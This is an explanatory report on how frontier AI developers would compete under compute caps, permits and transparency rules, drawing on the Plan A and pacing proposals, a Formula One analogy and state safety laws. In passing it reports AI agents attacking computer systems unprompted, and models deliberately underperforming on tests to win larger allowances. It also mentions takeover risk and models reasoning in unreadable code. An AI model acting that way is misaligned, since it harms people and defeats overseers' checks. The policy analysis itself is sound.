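# How frontier AI developers would compete under compute limits and transparency rules

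## The hypothetical rules and today's market for AI models

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. The best-known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the AI business of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are among the leaders in China. These companies compete mainly through their compute and their knowledge of how to turn it into capability. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, used to build and run AI models. Each company keeps much of its knowledge to itself.

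Under the hypothetical rules, a government would limit how much compute a developer may own or use, roughly as the US now limits sales of advanced chips to China, and would require developers to disclose how they build their models. No country combines these rules. But during 2026 a group of forecasters, then more than a thousand laboratory employees, and then the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals that go partway towards doing so. How the companies would compete under such rules is still an open question that depends a good deal on how the business works now.

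### How developers make and sell a model

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus a fairly short program that uses them to compute a reply. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model, has it predict each next word or word fragment, and adjusts the weights after every batch to make those predictions slightly better. If the model gave probability p to the fragment that came next, the penalty is −log p, and the pretraining loss is the average penalty over a long stretch of text. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so lower is better for both. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely fragments.

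Pretraining mainly gives a model broad knowledge. To make the model able to fix software or work through a legal file, developers train it further, now largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. This stage requires good tasks, graders that are hard to fool, and a great deal of compute just to generate the attempts.

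Running the finished model is called inference. Developers sell it by subscription, through apps such as ChatGPT and Claude, or by volume, through a programming interface that other firms build products on. The developer pays the large cost of training once per model. Copying the weights afterwards costs almost nothing, but every answer uses some chip time, so the cost of serving customers rises with use. Training and inference can largely use the same chips. Inference compute earns money today, while research compute, which is used for experiments or training, may or may not lead to a better model next year.

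A model also depends on its recipe, meaning its design, its training methods, and the choice and cleaning of its data. A better recipe gets more capability from the same compute, and one that a company keeps undisclosed is an algorithmic secret. A researcher who changes employer can carry such a secret in memory. Weights leak differently because nobody can memorise many billions of numbers. A thief has to copy them from a machine, which the developer can guard.

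Some developers release their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models, though the developer may still keep the data and training methods private. Rivals can also learn from a closed model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This gives them part of the capability without having to discover the method themselves. Anthropic maintains that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones through talent, loopholes in the chip controls and "large-scale distillation attacks". Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it has an interest in that explanation. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted that the company wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation but says it has never advocated a ban on open weights.

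### What "export-style" means

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has tightened the rules on advanced chips in steps since October 2022. The rules start with a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the chip behind much of the 2023 AI boom, scores about 15,800. Chips above certain scores are controlled, so sellers need a licence to supply them to some destinations and buyers, and the government can refuse it.

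According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), the bureau confirmed on 31 May 2026 that sales to any buyer whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in China require a licence, wherever the buyer itself is located. Officials disputed whether the rules had ever left a gap on this point. If they had, it may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without a licence for 18 months.

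Chinese developers could also get round the controls by renting chips in data centres abroad, which involved no imports. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule that has restricted this since 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is roughly 760 H100s, a small facility by frontier standards. The bureau adds together the computing of "linked data centres", sites that share work over a network, so that an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading chips across them. A later change of use can also trigger the licence requirement, even for a holder who had no part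 in the original sale. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The same rule adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the bureau sees a risk of diversion, but excludes many US-headquartered firms. It also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide tiered licensing system and which the Trump administration had declined to enforce. That earlier rule would have capped the total computing power that many countries could import, which is closer to rationing than anything now in force. Above the 12 million figure, a licence is required, and officials decide each application.

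A system like this would have to change if a government applied it to its own developers. Export controls restrict chips that buyers do not yet have, but American developers already own or rent theirs, so a domestic limit would have to cover chips already installed. It could cap a company's total compute or restrict how the company uses it, for instance with an inference floor, a rule that a minimum share of a developer's compute must serve outside customers. The November rule is a partial precedent, because it counts computing delivered to a class of customer as well as hardware shipped. It also illustrates the difficulty of accounting for compute, since frontier developers spread their work across several sites with different owners. However, a government can send auditors into data centers at home far more easily than abroad.

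The chip controls also have a different aim, which is to keep one group of developers behind another, whereas a domestic limit has no group to favour. Somebody therefore has to decide whether every company gets the same allowance, keeps a share of the compute it had, or may buy permits from the others. The choice would move a great deal of money between the companies.

The Chinese case is the best evidence available on how developers behave when compute is short, but it also differs from the hypothetical rules because Chinese developers can learn from what stronger rivals outside the limit release. If the limit applied to every leading developer, there would be no unrestricted rival ahead of them to copy. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative options from August 2026, counts a similar effect in favour of the US acting at home first, because US companies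 would have weaker models for Chinese companies to distil and worse algorithms for them to steal. If that is right, the Chinese record probably overstates how well a leading developer would do under a limit that applied to everyone.

### The main rivals in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the most capable public models. Anthropic and OpenAI get most of their income from their models. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's revenue was growing about threefold a year, and Anthropic's was growing faster. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who is no admirer of Anthropic, judged in September that it was winning the race and "beating OpenAI at its own game". He credited it with two consecutive profitable quarters. Anthropic has also talked of a total addressable market of $30 trillion, which is an estimate of potential sales rather than actual revenue.

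Google and Meta fund their data centres with advertising revenue, whether or not their models make money. Google also designs its own AI chips. SpaceX, which took over Musk's AI company xAI in 2026, has a rocket and satellite business to support its AI work. The Chinese developers are close behind in capability, as Anthropic acknowledges, and they work with a restricted supply of chips. They also publish the weights of many of their best models, which the leading American companies mostly do not.

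Compute is the hardest of these things to compare from outside. The split between research and customer use matters more than the number of chips, and that split is internal information. The AI Futures Project would send auditors into the companies, with access like that of a privileged employee, just to check that compute reported as serving customers is actually used for that. Capability is easier to compare for models that outsiders can test, since composite scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index combine many test results into one number. But public rankings don't show a developer's lead if it keeps a stronger model for its own researchers, so the group also wants auditors to see test results for internal models.

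### Where the proposals came from

The combination of compute limits and open research comes from *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group, led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, was known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race between developers ends very badly. The group stresses that the new scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this course Plan A.

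*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, describes how the plan would work. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them. They then trace existing chips through sales records and the size of the buildings that house them, and expect to find about 98.5%. All of these chips go into licensed data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. The existing companies keep training and selling models there, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s the countries hold the ceiling for some years at about the level of the best human experts, to allow work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims that people intend. Meanwhile, nearly all frontier research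 is published immediately, though the model weights stay secured. The group calls this total research transparency. The arrangement can work for only a limited time, because the group estimates that a secret project running on the missing 1.5% of chips would need somewhat more than a decade to become decisive.

Under Plan A, the world's stock of chips keeps growing, and governments hold back algorithmic progress instead. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project announcement, one participant preferred the reverse, letting algorithms advance while heavy restrictions on chip supply slow everything down, and guessed that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. The choice matters for competition because developers under Plan A share methods and have fairly plentiful chips, whereas under the alternative they would all be short of chips.

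On 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories then published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support work with other countries on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI that automates its own development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed, and that the request was for tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary, which is much less than a request to slow down. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures the next day and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the text. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the people building AI increasingly think a slowdown may be necessary, but that no laboratory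 can risk slowing down alone.

A week later the AI Futures Project published its domestic options, which it admits were less than a week's work. The simplest is to temporarily stop improving frontier models. The second would set rules for how companies divide their compute. The third would let companies use only older models, perhaps nine months old, to automate their own research. The fourth and most ambitious would legally cap the danger each company creates, as estimated by outside assessors.

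In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined in. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The plan has three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as an employee. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law currently prevents them from coordinating. Third, there would be agreement with authoritarian states, to the extent that it can be verified. Amodei insists that pacing does not mean halting training. Karpf reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both responded favourably,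 but asked why the leading company should have a say in how fast everyone develops AI.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, listed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period before a new frontier model may help to improve the next one, according to the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The law Amodei envisions would set the wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, which suggests that investors did not see the news as a disaster, though one morning's price is weak evidence.

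On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it. Altman and Brockman favour perplexity as the common measure. They also want competition to survive, and in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* they credit it with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

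All of these are proposals, apart from a few steps Anthropic has taken on its own, and they do not form a single programme. In mid-November, Anton Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knows what pacing means or how to carry it out. Anthropic's version is mostly about inspection and delay, and OpenAI's is about capability thresholds. Only the AI Futures Project proposes both compute restrictions and a duty to publish research, so its plans are closest to the hypothetical rules.

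The hypothetical assumes that compute limits shrink compute advantages and that transparency shrinks knowledge advantages. But a compute limit set above what the leader already uses changes nothing, and a rule about how each company divides its chips doesn't change which company has the most. Transparency also has limits, since a published method is of little use to a rival without the chips, data and staff to apply it, and even under Plan A the model weights would stay secret.

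## Compute limits and which of them narrow a leader's advantage

Suppose firm A has 4 million chips and firm B has 1 million of the same type. Real gaps can be wider. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A government could limit A and B in at least five ways. Some would give them equal compute, others would leave A with four times as much as B, and an inference floor could widen the gap, although it sounds neutral.

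### Five kinds of limit

If a cap limits each company to owning 2 million chips, A has to give up half its chips while B keeps all of its own, so the ratio falls to two to one. With a cap of 1 million, they are equal. The cap has to include rented chips, or A could sell half its chips to a data-centre operator and rent them back. The cap also takes away chips that A was using to serve customers, which is a serious drawback if the aim is only to slow research.

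Chips are fairly easy to count. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A would require chip factories, chip buyers and data centres to register, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the checking equipment might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

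A cap on research compute limits how many chips a company may use to run experiments, train new models or run AI agents that do research, but not how many it may own. It restricts the companies with the largest research programmes. To check compliance, auditors have to see which jobs the chips are running, not just count the chips.

An inference floor also restricts research, but as a percentage of each company's compute. Kokotajlo has suggested that companies use 80% of their compute for customers and 20% for research and development. The floor most restricts the company that devotes the largest share to research, which may well be the challenger. Suppose A already uses 70% of its chips to serve customers, while B is still building its product and uses only 40%. A then has 1.2 million research chips and B has 600,000. A 70% floor doesn't affect A but cuts B to 300,000, so A's advantage doubles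 from two to one to four to one. B also has to find customers for the 300,000 chips it can no longer use for research or leave them idle.

Tradable compute permits work like pollution permits. The government fixes a total, issues permits that each cover a set amount of compute, and lets companies buy and sell them. Every company above some size must hold enough permits to cover the compute it uses, and inspectors check that it does. In Plan A, countries use such a scheme to hold economic growth to one doubling a year, which determines the total amount of compute but not how companies divide it.

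A government could cap the capability of the models developers use for AI research without limiting their chips. Developers increasingly use their own models to write code and run experiments, so the company with the best internal model can improve its next one faster. The cap could restrict this work to models that score below a set level on a test or are older than a set age. It would constrain the company with the strongest unreleased model, but auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research.

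### Which limits change the ratio

The table applies each kind of limit to the two firms.

| Limit | A's research chips | B's research chips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million chips owned, with 5% used for research | 100,000 | 50,000 | 2 to 1 |
| 100,000 research chips per firm | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 to 1 |
| Inference floor and other duties that leave 5% for research | 200,000 | 50,000 | 4 to 1 |
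| 200,000 tradable research permits in total | what A buys | what B buys | depends on willingness to pay |
| Only older or weaker models may assist research | no limit | no limit | unchanged |

The equal result in the second row assumes that B can spare 100,000 chips, which are 2.5% of A's stock but 10% of B's. A would have 3.9 million chips left to earn money by serving customers and B would have 900,000, so A's relative advantage there would grow slightly.

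A uniform percentage shrinks the gap in absolute terms. If both firms used half their chips for research before the rule, A's margin falls from 1.5 million research chips to 150,000. But this may not help B much. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, and in that model progress slows in proportion to compute growth. If a rule halves both firms' pace, B needs twice as long to reach A's current level, so a six-month lead becomes a year unless B can copy A's methods. There may also be a minimum size for a useful training run, and B is more likely than A to fall below it.

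Absolute caps on chips owned or on research compute reduce the leader's raw compute advantage if they are low enough to constrain the leader. Inference floors and other rules that set the same percentage for every company don't reduce it. Permits do only if the government also controls how many each company can end up with. Both absolute caps reduce the leader's advantage in research, but only the cap on chips owned also reduces its advantage in serving customers.

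A capability cap affects a different advantage, the quality of the AI each firm uses for research. If an age limit leaves both firms using their own models from nine months ago, A's is probably still better than B's. A common score limit would bring the two models closer in quality. An age limit could do the same if A sells access to its old model, since B could use it for research too, unless A's terms forbid that.

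Plan A does not seem to depend on equal compute. It has a common compute ceiling, but according to Astral Codex Ten, it forecasts that in 2035 there will be about ten companies with at least 25% of the leader's compute, spread over three to six countries. A company with 25% would be where B is now, and it would keep up mainly because Plan A requires the leader to publish its methods.

### The August 2026 options in detail

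The AI Futures Project's domestic options mostly set percentages. The temporary stop, for example, could be an inference floor of 100%, which means a company would have to use its chips to serve outside customers or leave them idle. It couldn't train a new frontier model, though it might generate a stock of training data before the stop, and its engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run.

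The more lasting version requires at least 70% of compute to go to external inference and at least 25% to published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for improving capabilities. The group worries that capabilities research could look like external inference. For example, an outside firm could pay to generate training data with the developer's model and then sell the data back. The group would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data or logs of customer use. Embedded auditors would check compliance, with whistleblower interviews as a further safeguard.

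The group doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from capabilities research, because most projects mix the two. For the 25% of compute reserved for safety, it would therefore have companies publish the results and nearly all the code, with exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. A company that used this compute to improve its product would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. The minimum would start at around 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if all of it went into capabilities, and rise later. Companies could also donate the compute to outside safety organisations.

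The group then estimated the effect with its own forecasting model. The group assumed that the rules begin once AI can fully automate software engineering, that companies spend the free 5% on capabilities, and that the safety work produces capability gains worth another 5%. Under these assumptions, the package is equivalent to a 90% inference floor. It slows progress, but most of the extra time comes at fairly low capability levels. The group would rather have that time later, when the risks are greater and AI systems can do more of the safety work.

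That spillover could matter more to B than the floor does. The group assumes that A's published work yields capability gains worth 200,000 research chips and B's yields gains worth 50,000. If both firms could use all of it and none of the findings overlapped, A would have the equivalent of 450,000 chips and B 300,000, a ratio of only 1.5 to one. Those conditions favor B, but even without them most of the narrowing would come from the duty to publish.

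According to the group's model, the nine-month rule for models used in AI research, counted from the end of training, would allow faster progress than the compute minimums at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. The rule has the most effect if AI is improving itself quickly, so people who doubt that this will happen should expect it to impose little burden. The public would probably also get each new model before the developer's own researchers could use it. One reader, commenting under the AI Futures Project post, objected that it would be hard to say when training has ended, and worried that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on alignment.

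The maximum risk threshold limits estimated risk rather than compute. The government would average the outside assessors' estimates of the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an existential catastrophe. The group's example is a limit of roughly 1% per company per month. To reach that figure, it supposes that going at full speed from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts would take 18 months and carry a 75% risk of irreversible AI takeover. It then supposes that regulation could cut that risk to about 40%, and divides the remaining risk among three companies. All of these numbers are illustrative.

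Under a risk threshold, A could keep its 4 million chips. The threshold would often restrict the leader first, because its models are the most capable, but a leader that was also the most careful could pull further ahead. The group concedes that a government could abuse risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes, which would be harder with a percentage limit. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi was nevertheless most interested in the risk threshold, possibly combined with a minimum for safety compute.

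The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes that if automated AI research passes a set risk threshold, the government should give companies incentives to move compute and staff from that research to inference, new applications or safety work. Each company would be moving its own compute, so there is no particular reason to expect the ratio between companies to change.

All the options depend on outsiders being able to see and classify a company's work. Readers of the AI Futures Project post pointed out that Anthropic had voluntarily given an outside evaluator employee-level access and could withdraw it. One reader argued that no existing statute clearly lets the government ration compute, and that a new law with working enforcement would take four to six years. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws in days. A cap on research compute also requires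 governments to decide which uses to permit. A critic of the larger AI Futures Project plan complained that it hardly explains how they would do this, though it explains at length how they would see all compute use.

### Permits and who gets them

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose permits that cover only inference, to save energy and help smaller companies compete. They fear that a limit on all computation would be unrealistic and would harm research, whereas inference brings in most of the revenue and causes a large share of AI's emissions. Such permits would work against a government that instead wants to pace AI development. If A needs permits to serve customers but not to train models, it has a reason to move chips into research. An inference floor pushes chips from research to inference.

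In the model, a company that uses x units of compute suffers a performance loss of 1/x^k, where k is a positive number, so each additional unit helps less than the one before. The cost per unit is a. The company chooses x to minimize the sum of the loss and the total cost, 1/x^k + ax, which gives x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

With permits, the company can sell any unit it doesn't use at a price b, or buy more at the same price. Each unit it uses therefore costs a to run plus b, the price it could have got for the permit. The best number of units to use becomes x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), which is smaller whenever b is above zero. For example, if k and a are both 1 and b is 3, the company's use falls from one unit to half a unit.

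In this model, starting with more permits makes a company richer but doesn't change how much compute it uses. The model takes the permit price b as given, but if the cap were too loose to bind anyone, permits would be worth nothing and use would not fall. The model also leaves out competition between companies, though A might buy permits partly to keep them away from B. And if B can't easily borrow, the money from its allocation may determine how much research it can afford.

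Under grandfathering, the government gives out free permits in proportion to past use. If it issues 200,000 research permits to the two firms this way, A gets 160,000 and B gets 40,000. If each permit is priced at $10,000, A's permits are worth $1.6 billion and B's $400 million. Grandfathering favours companies that were large before the rules began, and a new company gets nothing.

Bornstein and Bedi prefer another free method, benchmarking. A company's allowance is the amount of computation it performs, multiplied by a standard for the power each operation should need and by an adjustment factor. Efficient companies get more permits than they need and can sell the rest, which could help an efficient start-up survive. But a company that performs four times as much computation gets four times the allowance, so A stays ahead. A company also gets more permits when it increases its computation,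 which makes the scheme more like an efficiency standard than a fixed cap. The regulator could use the adjustment factor to favour small companies.

They reject equal allowances because a company with hundreds of millions of users would have to turn some of them away. They also want permits to be free, since companies might move abroad to avoid paying for them.

An auction gives A no reward for its past size, and the government gets the money. It favours companies that can pay, which may exclude a start-up with a good idea. A can also spread the cost of a discovery over more customers than B can, so a research permit is probably worth more to A. A could outbid B until the ratio was well above four to one. If permits were given out free, A might end up with just as many by buying them from B, but B would at least get the money.

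Giving each firm 100,000 free permits would favour B the most, because A would have to pay B for any more. To keep the ratio down after trading, the government would also need to limit how many permits one company may hold, which would again be an absolute cap, with some trading below it. Bornstein and Bedi would let companies save unused permits for later years. In a scheme for research compute, saving would need a limit too, or A could save enough permits for one very large training run.

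### Formula One's sliding scale

Formula One motor racing already rations research in favour of weaker competitors. The FIA, the sport's governing body, limits how much each team may test in wind tunnels and in computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which is computer simulation of airflow around the car. PlanetF1's *F1’s secret battleground revealed amid preparations for 2026 revolution* reports that the team in first place gets 70% of a common baseline, and the allowance rises by five percentage points per place to 115% for tenth. The baseline is 320 wind-tunnel runs and 2,000 CFD tests in about two months, according to Motorsport Week's *Could the F1 grid be reshaped by the reset of aerodynamic testing*. The first-placed team therefore gets 224 wind-tunnel runs and the tenth gets 368.

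Formula 1's aerodynamic testing allowances change twice a year with the championship standings. The Race's *The aero restrictions each F1 team will face in 2026* reported that McLaren, the 2025 champion, began 2026 with the tightest limits, while Alpine and the new Cadillac team had the loosest. The rulebook the FIA (2026) issued in June has a section on reporting, inspection and audit for these tests.

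The scale has applied since 2021, and the evidence that it has brought the teams closer together is mixed. RacingNews365 observed that the midfield teams had become closer, but found that McLaren's rise during 2023 had little to do with the limits on its rivals. McLaren's team principal, Andrea Stella, mainly credited a reorganised aerodynamics department. Motorsport Week noted that McLaren was far ahead of everyone by the middle of 2025, even though the scale favours the teams behind. New engine and chassis rules then completely reordered the field in 2026, according to F1VILÁG's *Allison figyelmeztet* (2026), and Mercedes became dominant. Perhaps the scale makes it harder for one team to stay in front for long, but it has not prevented large leads. A spending limit and several changes to the design rules applied over the same years, so the scale's effect is hard to isolate.

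The scale also works because it applies to the same baseline for every firm. With a baseline of 100,000 research chips, A would get 70,000 and B 115,000. If a government instead applied the same percentages to 5% of each firm's own chips, A would get 140,000 and B 57,500, so A would still have more than twice as many as B.

Formula One also has trouble separating restricted from unrestricted work. *FIA imposes draconian rules on teams to stop cost cap exploitation* (Noble, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Formula One staff may no longer share offices with a team's other employees or work in open areas such as canteens. The aim, according to *FIA introduces strict new rule to shut F1 budget cap loophole* (Coop, 2026), is to stop people from working on the Formula One car while officially belonging to another department. An AI developer could do much the same with compute by labelling a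 research job as customer service.

Handicaps also depend on measuring performance correctly. A separate Formula 1 scheme gives weaker engine manufacturers extra upgrades. *Flawed Formula* (Hunt, 2026) describes how the scheme's 2026 test ranked Red Bull's combustion engine as the best despite Mercedes' dominance, so Mercedes got an extra upgrade too. The FIA plans to change the method for 2027. If an AI developer's allowance depended on its test scores, it would have a reason to make its models do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project expects companies might try this under its own proposals, but thinks auditors could probably catch them by training the models further on the tested tasks and reviewing the company's research.

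The analogy is weaker in other respects. Wind tunnels help teams design cars, whereas AI chips also serve paying customers, so a tight limit on chips owned would hurt the public as well as the leader. The FIA changes the design rules every few years, which makes some of the leader's knowledge obsolete, while an AI developer can use its best model to help build the next one. Teams also need the FIA's permission to race. Cadillac could test without the testing limits until it had an agreement in principle to join, and then had to accept them, according to The Race's *How Cadillac's F1 development will now be restricted*. An AI developer in a country outside the rules could sell its models, at least at home, without accepting any such limits.

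## Transparency rules and the secrets they would open

Better methods can substitute for chips. According to RAND, a US research institute, the compute that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023 because methods improved. A year of progress therefore had roughly the same effect as tripling compute. Suppose firm A has four times as many research chips as firm B and is a year ahead in its methods. Its advantage would be about 12 to one, and a rule that gave B all of A's methods would reduce it to four to one. This is only a rough guide to the value of one company's secrets, because developers published much of their work in those years and their rivals could use it.

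How much a transparency rule helps B depends on who learns what. A developer might have to publish safety reports, show more to auditors or officials in confidence, let rivals use its models, or publish nearly all its research. Existing rules cover only safety reports and confidential access, so they leave most algorithmic secrets intact. The hypothetical assumes less technical secrecy, which would require a government to give rivals access to models or make companies publish their research, and both ideas are still proposals.

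### Safety reports for the public

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations to train. They must publish a report with each new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can. The law doesn't require developers to describe their training methods, so they would hardly need to redact a cheaper way to train a model, though it would obviously be a trade secret.

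New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same thresholds and also requires frameworks and model reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the public has no right to see those reports. Companies may again redact trade secrets from what they publish. The state opened registration on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the maximum fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Fines of that size may be enough to make a company file a safety report, but they would not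 make it give up a secret worth billions.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which applies from 2027. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws as nearly identical, except that Illinois requires independent audits of large developers. Illinois also requires these developers to give employees an anonymous channel for reporting concerns, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). More states may copy the model, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. OpenAI has endorsed the state laws as the basis for a national standard, which is less surprising given how few secrets it would have to reveal under them. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that the federal government may still challenge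 or override some of these laws.

Developers used to disclose far more without any law requiring it. Fist, Khan and colleagues note in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that in 2020 OpenAI published details of the architecture, training recipe and data of GPT-3, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT. More recently, the average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which rates developers out of 100, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were most secretive about their training data and training compute. Part of the fall may be because the index added new questions and several new companies in 2025.

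Fist and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, want companies to return to the older habit voluntarily. They advise against legally requiring companies to disclose technical research and would limit compulsory publication to matters such as risk management. They consider the commercial cost manageable because most frontier developers in the US and China probably understand the general technical facts already. If so, publishing those facts would barely help B. B would gain more from the newest breakthroughs, which the group thinks may be less suitable for publication.

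### What officials and auditors see in confidence

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI covers more of how a model is built than the American state laws do. A company that signs it keeps a record of each model's architecture, training process, data sources and compute, and gives this to the EU's AI Office on request. It gives a shorter version to firms that build products on the model. For the most capable models, it also sends the office its safety framework and a detailed risk report. The public gets summaries at most, and the company may leave out commercially sensitive material. Officials in Brussels could therefore learn a good deal about how A trains its models, but they must keep it confidential, and B would learn very little.

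The code is voluntary, but it gives companies a convenient way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission was due to start enforcing the Act's rules for such models in August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. The Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, whether or not they signed the code, but the summary reveals much less than the data itself would.

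American federal arrangements are mostly confidential too. An executive order from June 2026 provides for a government review of powerful models before release. The review period is 30 days, down from 90 in a draft that the industry resisted, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). In August the White House met the leading developers to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the rulebook would stay private. This secrecy probably favours the companies that attended the meeting.

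Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly have developers share information privately. Some proposals would let more officials, but not competitors, see this information. For example, Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sharing New York's confidential reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

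The White House accord, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, relies on auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should run safety controls on its models, have an internal team check them, hire an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but there is no deadline for finishing the audits. The pledges remain voluntary. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings, so it can withhold the entire report.

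The accord also doesn't say who may do the auditing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a firm that helped design the controls and give it a narrow brief, while another paid for a thorough inspection, and both would have kept their promise. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but is right that the accord lacks these rules.

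Confidential access can be narrow. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, recently assessed the risk that developers lose control of their AI, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta taking part. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the assessment, said METR had to decide in advance what argument it wanted to make about risk, and then write questions with an obvious connection to that argument. For example, it could ask whether a company's models reasoned in an internal code that people can't read, and all four companies said theirs did not. But METR couldn't ask for a detailed description of a company's training process, although the answer might have exposed problems that nobody had thought to ask about.

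The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they liked. For months, only a very small group inside METR could see and discuss all of the material. In METR's first exercise inside a developer, only one employee had the information, and spent three weeks trying not to reveal any of it in meetings with a manager. A friend of Cotra's compared the assessment to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

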